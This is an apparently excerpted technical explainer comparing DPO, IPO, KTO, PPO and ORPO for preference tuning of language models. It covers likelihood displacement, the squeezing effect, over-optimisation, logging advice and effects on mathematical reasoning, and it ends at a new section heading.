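In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) compared PPO, DPO and KTO with ORPO, which combines SFT and preference learning in one loss and needs no reference model. They trained the 2023 model LLaMA-7B on about 20,000 examples, roughly half of them about safety, and used Llama 3.1 70B to judge responses to prompts from other datasets. The factuality and conciseness scores are the percentages of responses at least as good as a reference answer. Proactivity measures whether a refusal also offers guidance or a safe alternative, and diversity measures how much 16 responses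 to the same prompt differ.

| Method | Factuality | Safety | Conciseness | Proactivity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 60.5 | 60.2 | 48.7 | 9.9 | 53.6 |
| PPO | 58.9 | 86.2 | 56.1 | 46.1 | 53.6 |
| DPO | 66.2 | 91.7 | 25.6 | 63.2 | 52.2 |
| KTO | 66.9 | 80.3 | 31.9 | 36.8 | 50.0 |
| ORPO | 62.1 | 71.2 | 44.1 | 22.7 | 55.9 |

DPO had the best safety score, and its long answers often included useful advice alongside a refusal. The same tendency to write long answers made it the least concise method on harmless prompts. KTO's small lead over DPO on factuality could be due to chance.

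Janiak and colleagues conclude that PPO best balances conciseness with proactivity, but their tables give conflicting figures for conciseness. At a low sampling temperature, PPO's conciseness score on these prompts is 58% in one table, but the error rate in another implies 17%. The AI judge also agreed with people only 63% of the time on conciseness, compared with 98% on safety.

The safety ranking didn't hold for a second model. On harmful prompts from the BeaverTails dataset, LLaMA-7B gave a harmful answer 11% of the time after DPO, 18% after PPO and 29% after KTO. With Qwen2, which wasn't tested with PPO, the rate was 42% after DPO and 17% after KTO. The paper's summary that PPO and DPO lead on safety therefore applies only to LLaMA-7B. The methods also had unequal settings, since beta was 0.5 for KTO and 0.1 for DPO, and the researchers tuned only PPO's KL penalty.

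These results don't show that either DPO or PPO is better in general. DPO is easier to run, so it is a sensible method to try first for a team without a working reinforcement learning system.

### What developers use

Tülu 3's preference stage uses DPO. Liu and colleagues report that Meta's Llama models also used DPO, with an extra loss term to keep the chosen responses probable. Neither recipe uses IPO or KTO.

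Reinforcement learning has taken over much of the work on mathematics and code, where a program can check the result. In methods like DeepSeek R1's, the policy tries many solutions and learns from those that pass, so it can find approaches that aren't in any dataset of pairs. Liu and colleagues cite R1 and OpenAI's o1 as evidence that standard DPO misses the benefits of this exploration.

Preference tuning is still used for qualities that a program can't easily check, such as tone, helpfulness and when to decline a request, though reinforcement learning is an alternative there too. These recipes date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may use different ones.

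### A decision procedure

The first step applies to every project. The right choice after that depends on the data.

1. **If there is no SFT model, train one.** It needn't take much data. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, SFT on about 21,000 conversations, a tenth of the dataset, was enough for each method to reach at least 95% of its full-data chat score. If even that is impractical, KTO is a better bet than DPO or IPO, because its chat quality held up without SFT in Saeidi and colleagues' tests.

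2. **If a program can check the answers, use reinforcement learning.** This requires sampling many responses during training. A team that can't afford it can sample several solutions per problem once, check them, and train with DPO on pairs of right and wrong solutions. KTO can also use the problems where every solution is right or every solution is wrong, which provide no such pairs.

3. **If the data are thumbs-up and thumbs-down logs, use KTO.** Before training, compare the prompts in the two groups. If most of the thumbs-down come from one kind of task, balance the groups within each task. Then set the two weights from the label counts.

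4. **If the pairs are clean, start with DPO.** Clean pairs have a clear difference in quality and few labelling errors. Equal tuning showed no consistent gain from IPO on such data, and splitting the pairs for KTO discards the direct comparison.

5. **If the verdicts are unanimous and training will repeat them many times, try IPO.** Its finite target matters most here. With a single pass over the data, DPO may stop early enough to avoid extreme margins. Trying IPO costs little beyond a search for tau.

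6. **If the pairs are noisy, find out why.** KTO is worth trying when the noise comes from mistakes. If judges really want different things, IPO is usually a better choice, since KTO tends to side fully with the majority. Extra verdicts on a sample of pairs can help to tell mistakes from real disagreement.

If two methods remain plausible, each should get its own search over learning rates and beta or tau, starting from the same SFT model. The best run of each should then be repeated with a different random seed. If the gap between the methods is no larger than the gap between repeats of the same method, the one that is easier to run is the better choice.

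## Why the training loss can improve while the model gets worse

A lower DPO or IPO loss means the policy better separates the chosen and rejected responses in its training pairs, but the responses it writes may not be better. Training can lower the loss while moving probability to responses that no judge has seen, leaving many pairs in the wrong order, or taking the policy so far from the reference model that its answers get worse.

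### Where the lost probability goes

Likelihood displacement occurs when the average log-probability of chosen responses falls while the loss improves. Suppose the policy starts by giving the chosen response to a prompt 40% of the time, the rejected response 40% of the time and other responses 20% of the time. After training, the figures are 20%, 1% and 79%. The chosen response's log-ratio is −0.7 and the rejected response's is −3.7, so the margin is 3. With beta and tau at 0.1, the DPO loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.554 and the IPO loss from 25 to 4, even though the policy now mostly gives responses that nobody has compared with others.

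*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen response, and catastrophic if they are much worse. The paper leaves open whether KTO has the same problem.

Earlier work attributed displacement to limited model capacity, responses with many tokens, or interactions between many training examples. Razin and colleagues showed that it can happen without any of these. Each of their prompts asked the model whether it agreed with a statement, and the answer was a single token. After one pass of SFT on the chosen answers, they ran DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest drop in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

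| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen token | Tokens that gained most |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" in several forms, another form of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", other forms of "no" |
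| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", other forms of "sure" |

The other forms differ only in capitalisation or a leading space, but they are separate tokens. When the two answers were opposites, the probability went to these forms, so even Llama's drop from 99% to 3% was harmless. But when they meant nearly the same thing, tokens with the opposite meaning gained probability. For example, training OLMo and Gemma to say "No" instead of "Never" made them more likely to say "Yes".

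Replacing DPO with IPO gave similar results, as did skipping SFT. The sizes of these drops don't carry over to real runs, which use thousands of prompts and long responses.

### Why similar responses fall together

A short calculation shows how the chosen response can lose probability. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. A small DPO step on one pair moves the parameters in the direction g_w − g_l, and so does an IPO step until the margin reaches its target. To a first approximation, the log-probability of the chosen response then changes in proportion to

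g_w · g_w − g_w · g_l

The dot product of two vectors is large when both are long and point the same way. The first term, which is never negative, is the effect of pushing the chosen response up. The second is the side effect of pushing the rejected response down. If the model represents the two responses in similar ways, the side effect can exceed the first term, making the chosen response less likely. The margin changes in proportion to the squared length of g_w − g_l, so a small enough step never reduces it.

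Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025) derive the same condition in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs* and show that the balance can change during a run. When they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with DPO, the log-probability of chosen responses rose slowly at first and then fell, while that of rejected responses fell throughout. A trial that stops early could miss the displacement.

The calculation doesn't explain why "Yes" gains when the model learns to prefer "No" to "Never", so Razin and colleagues look at the model's last layer. The model turns the text so far into a vector called the hidden embedding, and each token in the vocabulary also has a vector. The dot product of the two vectors is the token's score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training on the pair moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". The subtraction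 cancels what the two words have in common, which is most of their meaning.

In a made-up example with two-dimensional vectors, the first number is how negative a word is and the second is how mild it is. "No" minus "Never" is (−1, 1), and the table shows the effect of moving the hidden embedding by that amount.

| Token | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
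| No | (2, 1) | −1 | 80% | 13% |
| Never | (3, 0) | −3 | 10% | 0.2% |
| Yes | (−2, 1) | +3 | 10% | 87% |

The margin of "No" over "Never" has grown by 2, so the loss has improved, but the model now outputs "Yes". In real training, the token vectors also change, which favors "No", so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

### The CHES score

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. To compute it, run the model over the chosen response and add up the hidden embeddings from which it predicts each token. Call the total H_w, and do the same for the rejected response to get H_l. The score is

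CHES = H_w · H_l − H_w · H_w

This is the earlier expression with the sign reversed and hidden embeddings in place of gradients. A high score predicts that the chosen response will lose probability. If H_w is (2, 1), a rejected response with a total of (3, 1) gives a score of 2, while one with a total of (−1, 2) gives −5.

The theorem behind the CHES score treats hidden embeddings as if training could adjust each one freely, and it multiplies every dot product between two embeddings by its own coefficient between −2 and 2. Most of these coefficients were positive in practice, so CHES simplifies the theorem by setting them all to 1.

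The CHES score still predicted displacement well. Razin and colleagues scored every pair in the UltraFeedback dataset, selected five subsets of 512 pairs ranging from the lowest scores to the highest, and trained a model with DPO on each subset separately. For OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, ranking the subsets by CHES score gave the same order as ranking them by displacement. For any one model, a score unrelated to displacement would match that order by chance about once in 120 tries. Chosen responses became more likely after training on the lowest-scoring pairs and much less likely after training on the highest-scoring ones. Results were similar on a second dataset, AlpacaFarm, and with IPO.

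Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement. In almost every subset of pairs selected for small edit distance, the chosen responses became more likely on average, although earlier work had suggested that such pairs cause displacement. Two responses can share few words and still have similar representations in the model, as two differently worded refusals might. The dot product of the two responses' final hidden embeddings did not predict displacement either.

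CHES is biased by length because nearly all the dot products between hidden embeddings are positive (over 99% for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback), so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms and raises the score. A length-normalised version corrects for this. The score also doesn't predict which responses will gain the lost probability, so it can't distinguish harmful displacement from harmless.

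### The squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes a cause other than similarity, called the squeezing effect. When training lowers the probability of a response that is already unlikely, probability moves to the model's most likely response.

The effect comes from the softmax function. Suppose the model is predicting a single token and training can adjust each candidate token's score directly. A step of size 1 that lowers the log-probability of the rejected token subtracts 1 from its score, then adds each token's current probability to that token's own score, so the most likely token gets the largest boost. The table compares a step against an unlikely token, D, with a step against the most likely one, A.

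| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80% | 60% |
| B | 20% | 14% | 28% |
| C | 9% | 5.6% | 11% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

Pushing down D frees less than one percentage point of probability, yet A gains ten, mostly from B and C. If B were the chosen token, it would need a strong upward push just to stay at 20%. Pushing down A, by contrast, spreads probability over the alternatives.

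Off-policy pairs are more prone to squeezing because the model often assigns low probability to both responses, whereas it assigns fairly high probability to its own samples. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, traces the effect to rejected responses that are too easy for the model to reject. DPO gives such pairs less weight, but often doesn't reduce it enough.

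To test the account, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs. During DPO, the log-probabilities of the original responses fell, as did those of the many other responses they tracked, including rephrasings of both originals. The probability moved to the tokens the model rated most likely. The total log-probability of the most likely next token at each position of the chosen response rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. A model with probability this concentrated is more likely to repeat itself. Eight passes is a lot for DPO, so the effect is probably smaller in a normal run.

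Jian and colleagues saw the same thing on a single arithmetic problem, 11 × 12. They trained a small Qwen model to prefer five correct responses to five incorrect ones, leaving its most likely response out of both sets. The correct responses gained probability and the incorrect ones lost it, as intended, but the omitted response also gained probability.

On-policy data reduces squeezing but doesn't prevent displacement, because two samples from the same model can be very similar. Razin and colleagues used on-policy pairs in their refusal experiment, where training on refusals made models comply with more harmful requests.

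### Pairs that stay in the wrong order

A DPO model often gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one, even on its own training pairs. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the policy gives the chosen response the higher probability. This is stricter than the accuracy in a trainer's log, which counts a pair as correct once training has raised the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's.

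On the AlpacaFarm validation data, four public models tuned with DPO or RLHF had ranking accuracies of 40% to 42%. These figures are low partly because chosen responses tend to be longer, and longer responses have lower probabilities. With probabilities adjusted for length, the accuracies were 53% or 54%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Perfect training on perfect data would have given more than 90% in most cases.

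The reference model largely determines which pairs end up in the right order. Suppose its log-probability for the rejected response is higher than for the chosen one by c. The policy ranks the pair correctly only when the DPO loss on it is at most

−log sigma(beta × c)

A pair starts in the wrong order when the reference model gives the rejected response a higher log-probability than the preferred one, by an amount c. With beta at 0.1, DPO's loss on that pair has to fall from 0.693 to 0.644 to correct the order if c is 1, to 0.313 if c is 10 and to 0.007 if c is 50. Most runs stop long before the loss reaches 0.007. When Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue data, fewer than 10% of the pairs that started in the wrong order had switched by the time validation loss was lowest. Training mostly widened the margin on pairs the model already ranked correctly.

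Low ranking accuracy isn't necessarily a fault, since users see what the model writes, not how it ranks texts written by others. Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. In their experiments, it rose together with win rate early in training, when the policy was still close to the reference model. Later, the win rate fell while ranking accuracy and the loss on held-out pairs kept improving. They suspect that widening the margin too far damages abilities the model acquired in pretraining.

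### When the policy cannot express the true reward

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO can make a model worse even with unlimited, correctly labelled preference pairs and perfect optimisation. A shortage of data or training time could still explain many of the failures described above.

The derivation of DPO assumes a policy flexible enough for its implicit reward to match the true one. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so it can produce only some implicit rewards, and the true reward is usually not among them. DPO then finds the available reward that best agrees with the judges' preferences, weighting each pair of responses by how often it appears in the data. The result therefore depends on which comparisons the dataset contains.

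Gopalan and colleagues give an example with three responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter, t, and produces A, B and C in proportion to e^t, e^−t and 1. At t = 0, it produces each a third of the time, for an average reward of 2. Raising t makes A more likely and B less likely, so A and B can't both be more likely than C.

If nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, DPO must raise t to learn that A is better than C. The table gives the exact optimum for different mixtures of comparisons, with beta set to 1.

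| Comparisons in the data | t | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| Nearly all A against C | 1 | 67% | 9% | 24% | 1.85 |
| Nearly all A against B | −0.5 | 19% | 51% | 31% | 2.20 |
| All three equally often | −0.43 | 21% | 48% | 31% | 2.17 |

In the second row, the best response has lost most of its probability and the average reward has dropped, even when every label is right and the loss is at its minimum. Comparisons of A with C only need to be about 3.7 times as common as each of the other two kinds for DPO to move t the wrong way. RLHF with an accurate reward model can't end up below the starting reward, because leaving the policy unchanged would score higher.

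The result fits Shi and colleagues' finding that RLHF does at least as well as DPO when only the policy is too limited, and it shows how badly DPO can do in that case. It can't show how often this happens in a model with billions of parameters, which is far less constrained than one with a single parameter. The general analysis also covers only large values of beta, which keep the policy close to the reference model.

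In the accompanying experiments, average accuracy rose even though accuracy fell in some subjects, but these results don't settle the question. After DPO on UltraFeedback, Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, rose from 25.4% to 27.1%. It improved in engineering and chemistry, but fell from 38.1% to 32.6% in history, from 55.9% to 52.4% in biology and from 27.3% to 23.6% in law. IPO raised the average to 31.7% with no loss in these three subjects. Gopalan and colleagues were testing their own method, AuxDPO, which did better than both DPO and IPO.

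### Moving too far from the reference model

In RLHF, over-optimisation means raising the reward model's score so far that the responses' real quality falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and training policies against a weaker imitation of it. DPO and IPO have no separate reward model to exploit, but they show a similar pattern.

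Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with seven values of beta for each method. GPT-4 compared the summaries with those in the dataset. As the KL divergence from the reference model grew, the win rate first rose and then fell. The curve followed a formula that Gao and colleagues had found for RLHF:

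win rate ≈ d × (a − b × log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence

Here a and b are constants fitted to the data. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the data support the hump shape more strongly than the formula.

Quality often peaked early in training. With a weak constraint, the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best after about a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse as the KL divergence kept growing. IPO was less prone to this than DPO and showed little or no decline at the largest size, which fits the argument for a finite target margin. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately under every method.

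Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the training accuracy of the implicit reward was clearly related to the win rate. Mahadik and colleagues similarly found that held-out loss is a poor guide to the best settings.

A model can learn to favour length too strongly, because if judges tend to prefer longer summaries, making every summary longer is an easy way to lower the loss. The implicit reward followed response length most closely in the smallest model and in runs with a tight KL constraint, perhaps because a policy with little room to change learns the simplest pattern first. Penalising length didn't prevent over-optimisation, so length can't be the whole explanation. Rafailov and colleagues also attribute the problem to the loss leaving the probabilities of responses outside the dataset free to change. In a small artificial task with one preference pair, DPO and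 IPO both moved substantial probability to sequences that weren't in the data.

These models are old and small, and most of the evidence comes from one summarisation task, though Gemma 2 2B and Anthropic's dialogue data showed similar trends. The early peak is a good reason to save several checkpoints during the first pass for any model.

### Why displacement is often harmless

DPO has improved many models while lowering the probability of the chosen responses, so a drop in that probability does not always mean the model has got worse.

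Chosen responses are expected to become somewhat less likely during preference training if developers follow the usual procedure of first running SFT on them. After SFT, those responses are roughly what the reference model would write, so their average log-ratio is approximately −KL(reference model || policy), which is zero before preference training and negative as soon as the policy changes. In Rafailov and colleagues' summarisation runs, quality improved at first as this average fell, and got worse only when it had fallen a long way. They conclude that some decline is necessary for improvement. This argument is weaker for on-policy pairs if the SFT data came from elsewhere, because the chosen responses are then the better half of the reference model's own samples, and successful training should make responses like them more common.

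The chosen response may also not be very good. In the late-parcel example, the apology was chosen even though it didn't say where the parcel was. If training shifts probability from that apology to a reply that answers the question, the model has improved.

Finally, the probability of any single long response is so small that halving it hardly matters. It matters more whether similar responses also become less likely, as the rephrasings did in Ren and Sutherland's experiments, and what the model writes instead. Razin and colleagues accept that displacement is probably often harmless when the goal is general instruction following. Their evidence of serious harm comes from pairs whose two responses mean nearly the same thing and from training on refusals. A falling log-probability is therefore a reason to read the model's new responses, but isn't enough to show that the model has got worse.

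### What to log during a run

Five measurements cover most of these problems. The first three need only the preference pairs:

- **Chosen log-probability**, on training pairs and on a fixed set of held-out pairs.
- **Rejected log-probability**, on the same pairs and plotted separately.
- **Margin**, with a note of whether the trainer has already multiplied it by beta.
- **KL divergence from the reference model**, averaged over responses that the policy writes itself. The log-ratios of the recorded pairs are no substitute, because the policy may have moved its probability elsewhere.
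- **Response length**, from the same fresh samples.

DPO and IPO don't sample during training, so the last two require generating responses separately. Sampling on a few hundred held-out prompts at each checkpoint should be enough to show a trend, and you can also read the responses.

| Pattern | Possible explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Margin rises and chosen log-probability holds or rises | Training is working on these pairs | Continue, and keep testing other abilities |
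| Margin rises but both log-probabilities fall | Displacement, which may be harmless | Sample responses to the prompts whose chosen responses fell most |
| Chosen log-probability rises, then falls | The side effect of pushing down rejected responses has become dominant | Compare responses from before and after the turn |
| Both log-probabilities fall and samples become repetitive | Squeezing towards the model's favourite responses | Check how likely the rejected responses were before training |
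| Loss improves while KL keeps climbing | Possible over-optimisation | Compare response quality with earlier checkpoints |
| Responses keep getting longer | The policy has learned that length wins | Compare quality at similar lengths |

The KL value at which quality peaks depends on the model, the method and the data, so no single value works as a general limit. A fall of 10 in the log-probability of the chosen response is large for a 20-token answer but small for a 500-token one. Dividing by the number of tokens makes the two comparable.

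## When preference tuning weakens reasoning

Preference tuning can weaken a model's reasoning or improve it. In published tests, DPO cut one model's GSM8K score from 88% to 27% and raised another's from 49% to 55%. The largest losses came from training on right and wrong solutions to mathematics problems. Training on chat preferences has more often left mathematics scores unchanged or raised them. For example, KTO raised Zephyr's GSM8K score by 14.5 points.

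### Losses after training on mathematics solutions

In *Full-Step-DPO*, Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters that had already been through SFT on mathematics. They took problems from an existing set based on the GSM8K and MATH training data. For each problem, they sampled 32 solutions, used a scoring model to pick four right and four wrong ones, and formed 16 pairs. They trained for one pass, with beta at 0.05 and a learning rate of 5e-7. The table shows each model's scores before and after plain DPO, which was one of their baselines. GaoKao 2023 contains 385 problems from the Chinese university entrance exam.

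| Starting model | GSM8K | MATH | GaoKao 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 77.7 → 70.7 (−7.0) | 28.2 → 24.8 | 15.8 → 15.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-SFT | 78.5 → 62.3 (−16.2) | 32.6 → 23.4 | 20.5 → 11.7 |
| DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT | 86.4 → 87.3 (+0.9) | 51.7 → 51.7 | 30.4 → 31.2 |
| Qwen2-7B-SFT | 88.3 → 27.3 (−61.0) | 53.9 → 20.0 | 33.0 → 8.8 |

DPO wrecked the Qwen2 model, clearly hurt the Llama and Mistral models, and left DeepSeekMath about where it was. (The paper prints Qwen2's loss on MATH as 23.9 points, but the two scores differ by 33.9.)

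Jian and colleagues found smaller losses in reasoning in smaller models. They chose GSM8K problems that the policy often got wrong and collected correct solutions from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a larger reasoning model. After SFT on these solutions, they ran DPO on pairs that each contained one of the solutions and a new answer from the policy.

| GSM8K | Original model | After SFT | After SFT and DPO |
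|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 36.3 | 44.3 | 35.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5.1 | 50.5 | 49.6 |

The size of the loss depends on the baseline. Compared with the SFT model, DPO alone lowered Qwen's score by 8.9 points and Llama's by 0.9. Compared with the original model, SFT and DPO together lowered Qwen's score by 0.9 points and raised Llama's by 44.5. The comparison with the original model shows whether running both stages was worthwhile.

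Both papers propose a method to replace plain DPO, so a weak DPO baseline would make their methods look better. In both, the new method beat the SFT model on GSM8K every time. Each paper lists only one group of settings for plain DPO on these models, and Mahadik and colleagues found that poor settings can leave a model below its SFT starting point. Jian and colleagues used batches of only four pairs and made three passes over the data. Xu and colleagues made one pass, but each of their solutions belonged to about four pairs, so the model was trained on it about four times. These results show that DPO can seriously damage mathematical reasoning, but not that a carefully tuned run would have done so.

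### Gains and small losses after other preferences

*LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared many preference methods on Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B. The models went through SFT on 200,000 chat conversations and then trained on UltraFeedback. The table gives GSM8K scores for five of the methods. R-DPO is a version of DPO that penalises length.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
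| SFT only | 49.2 | 82.2 |
| DPO | 55.0 | 84.5 |
| IPO | 54.4 | 84.2 |
| KTO | 53.4 | 85.0 |
| R-DPO | 39.6 | 84.2 |
| ORPO | 44.4 | 67.5 |

DPO, IPO and KTO all improved on the SFT model. The Llama gains of 4 to 6 points are probably real, while the Qwen gains of 2 to 3 points could be due to chance. Qu and colleagues were proposing a rival to DPO and would have benefited from plain DPO doing badly, but it scored one point higher than their own method on Llama. This makes the result more convincing than a similar one from a paper promoting DPO.

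However, the comparison starts from the SFT models and includes no scores for the base models. SFT on chat may have made the models worse at mathematics, in which case preference tuning may only have recovered some of the lost ability. The ORPO and R-DPO results also show that a small change to the loss function can turn a gain into a large regression on one model but not on another.

*RoadMapper* (2026) reports a mixed result from using DPO to train a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to judge roadmaps, which are structured plans for solving research problems. The model wrote ten evaluations of each roadmap, and seven experts voted on them. The evaluation with the most votes became the chosen response and the runner-up became the rejected one. The dataset had 818 pairs, including 36 added to correct formatting mistakes.

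| Test | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.83 | 78.11 |
| MATH-500 (500 problems from MATH) | 88.40 | 87.80 |
| MBPP | 69.56 | 71.90 |
| LiveBench, reasoning tasks | 83.50 | 85.50 |

The change on MATH-500 amounts to three problems, and the gain on MBPP to ten. The GSM8K drop is harder to dismiss. The paper gives the size of GSM8K as 8,792 problems, which is the training and test sets combined, and no whole number of correct answers out of the usual 1,319 test problems gives 78.11%. If the researchers tested on all 8,792, the model got about 150 fewer problems right, more than chance would easily explain. But training lasted only about 100 steps (two passes over 818 pairs in batches of 16), so this experiment is weak evidence about longer runs.

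### Preference pairs that improve or restore reasoning

In an early success, Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024, *PORT*) used correct worked solutions from existing datasets as the chosen responses. They made the rejected ones by prompting a weaker model or by changing digits in the correct solution. Training on these pairs raised the GSM8K accuracy of Mistral-7B and Falcon2-11B. These models are old, but the result shows that training on preference pairs about mathematics doesn't have to make a model worse at mathematics.

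In *CantoneseLLM v2* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), DPO helped repair damage from an earlier stage. The team adapted two Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters, to reason in Cantonese. They first trained the base models on text about Hong Kong, much of it in written Chinese or Cantonese. They then added the difference in weights between an official Qwen3 chat or reasoning model and its base model. This let the adapted models follow instructions without further training.

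The damage occurred during SFT. No large collection of Cantonese reasoning exists, so the team had to use machine-translated examples. After SFT on a limited amount of this data, the 30-billion-parameter model's reasoning shrank to a tenth of its former length. The 8-billion-parameter model often left its reasoning block empty, and benchmark scores fell.

DPO brought the reasoning block back, particularly in the smaller model, but recovered only part of the lost performance. Cheng and colleagues conclude that DPO restored the format of reasoning but could not supply the ability to solve problems. Reinforcement learning with answers that a program could check recovered most of the remaining loss. The larger model finished at 73.2 on a benchmark of Cantonese language and Hong Kong knowledge, 1.2 points below its score before SFT. For the smaller model, DPO took 14 GPU-hours and reinforcement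 learning took 441.

### Good steps in wrong solutions

A common explanation for lower scores on mathematics is that right and wrong solutions share most of their steps, so a method that rejects a whole solution also penalizes its correct steps. Xu and colleagues attribute this argument to the Step-DPO paper. Step-DPO trains only on the first wrong step and a correct alternative to it. A short example shows when the argument holds.

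A shop opens 3 boxes of 12 pens, throws away 7 broken ones and sells the rest for $2 each. How much money does it take in? The table gives a right and a wrong solution, with made-up log-ratios for each step after some DPO training.

| Step | Chosen solution | Log-ratio | Rejected solution | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 12 = 36 | −1.0 | 3 × 12 = 36 | −1.0 |
| 2 | 36 − 7 = 29 | −0.2 | 36 − 7 = 31 | −2.0 |
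| 3 | 29 × 2 = 58 | −0.3 | 31 × 2 = 62 | −2.5 |
| Total | | −1.5 | | −5.5 |

The rejected solution's only mistake is in step 2. Both solutions open with the same correct first step, which has the same probability in both. It therefore cancels out of the margin, and DPO doesn't directly penalize it.

The cancellation doesn't keep step 1 from becoming less likely either. The model here is only 37% as likely to begin correctly as it was before, but the loss doesn't penalize that drop. The margin is 4 and the loss, with beta at 0.1, is 0.513, exactly what they would be if step 1 had kept its original probability.

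DPO makes step 3 of the rejected solution less likely because of a mistake one line earlier, even though multiplying 31 by 2 to get 62 is correct. It would do the same to a correct first step worded differently from the chosen solution's. If the rejected solution had begun "Each box holds 12 pens, so there are 36", DPO would make that true sentence less likely, with no identical text in the chosen solution to cancel the effect. This is probably the usual case, since solutions sampled separately rarely match word for word for long. Making the chosen solution's wording more likely may offset some of the damage, because the model is likely to represent the two sentences in similar ways. But similar representations also raise the risk of likelihood displacement.

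Some experimental results fit this explanation. In Xu and colleagues' tests, Step-DPO raised GSM8K scores by 0.1 to 1.9 points on all four models. But Step-DPO used different pairs from plain DPO, and two of the models were checkpoints that Step-DPO's developers had released. Training on single steps also changes far fewer tokens per pair, which could limit the damage whatever its cause.

Xu and colleagues' own method, Full-Step-DPO, seems to offer a better test because it keeps whole solutions. It scores each step from 0 to 1 and pushes down the lowest-scoring steps of a rejected solution hardest. Qwen2 scored 89.3 on GSM8K with this method and 27.3 with plain DPO. However, the weights differ too little for the sparing of good steps to explain that gap. In a rejected solution, they are proportional to

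e^(−0.5 × score)

so a step with a perfect score still receives 61% of the push on a step with a score of 0. If the three rejected steps in the example scored 0.6, 0.05 and 0.05, their shares of the push would be 28%, 36% and 36%, compared with 33% each under equal weighting.

The methods also differ in scale, which may matter more. The weights in Full-Step-DPO add up to 1 for each solution, so a solution with ten steps gets no more total weight than one with five. Plain DPO has no such limit. Xu and colleagues say their method is equivalent to plain DPO when the weights are equal, but this overlooks the difference in scale.

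Two other results count against the explanation. In *PORT*, the altered solutions were nearly identical to the correct ones, and accuracy still rose. In *RoadMapper*, the chosen and rejected evaluations were also very similar, because the researchers deliberately used the runner-up as the rejected response, and mathematics scores barely changed. DPO can penalize good steps, but none of these studies shows that this caused the large losses.

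### Style and length

Judges of chat responses often reward polish, friendliness and detail, so training on their preferences may favour these qualities over correct reasoning. This could explain why chat preferences fail to improve reasoning, but it is a less convincing explanation for losses, because DPO, IPO and KTO all raised GSM8K scores in Qu and colleagues' experiments with chat data.

A preference for longer answers might help with mathematics by encouraging the model to write out its steps. Consistent with this idea, R-DPO, which penalizes length, lost 9.6 points on Llama, but it gained 2 points on Qwen, which is evidence against the idea.

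Another result in the same paper suggests that gains in chat quality can depend heavily on the judge. Qu and colleagues retested public Llama 3 8B checkpoints from an earlier study on Arena-Hard because OpenAI had retired the original judge. The table gives the scores with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Method | Arena-Hard v0.1 | Arena-Hard v2.0, hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.4 | 9.2 |
| DPO | 16.3 | 2.3 |
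| IPO | 13.4 | 1.4 |
| KTO | 10.3 | 0.7 |

Every preference-tuned checkpoint that Qu and colleagues tested scored below the SFT model on Arena-Hard, although preference tuning had improved results on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench. In the equal-tuning comparison described earlier, DPO had raised a different Llama model's Arena-Hard score from 2.6 to 19.0. The new judge may give less weight to style and more to correctness on difficult prompts. Qu and colleagues conclude more cautiously that scores from the old and new judges may not be comparable, and they left Arena-Hard out of their main results. The table is a reason to distrust a single chat benchmark, but it doesn't measure reasoning separately.

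### Forgetting

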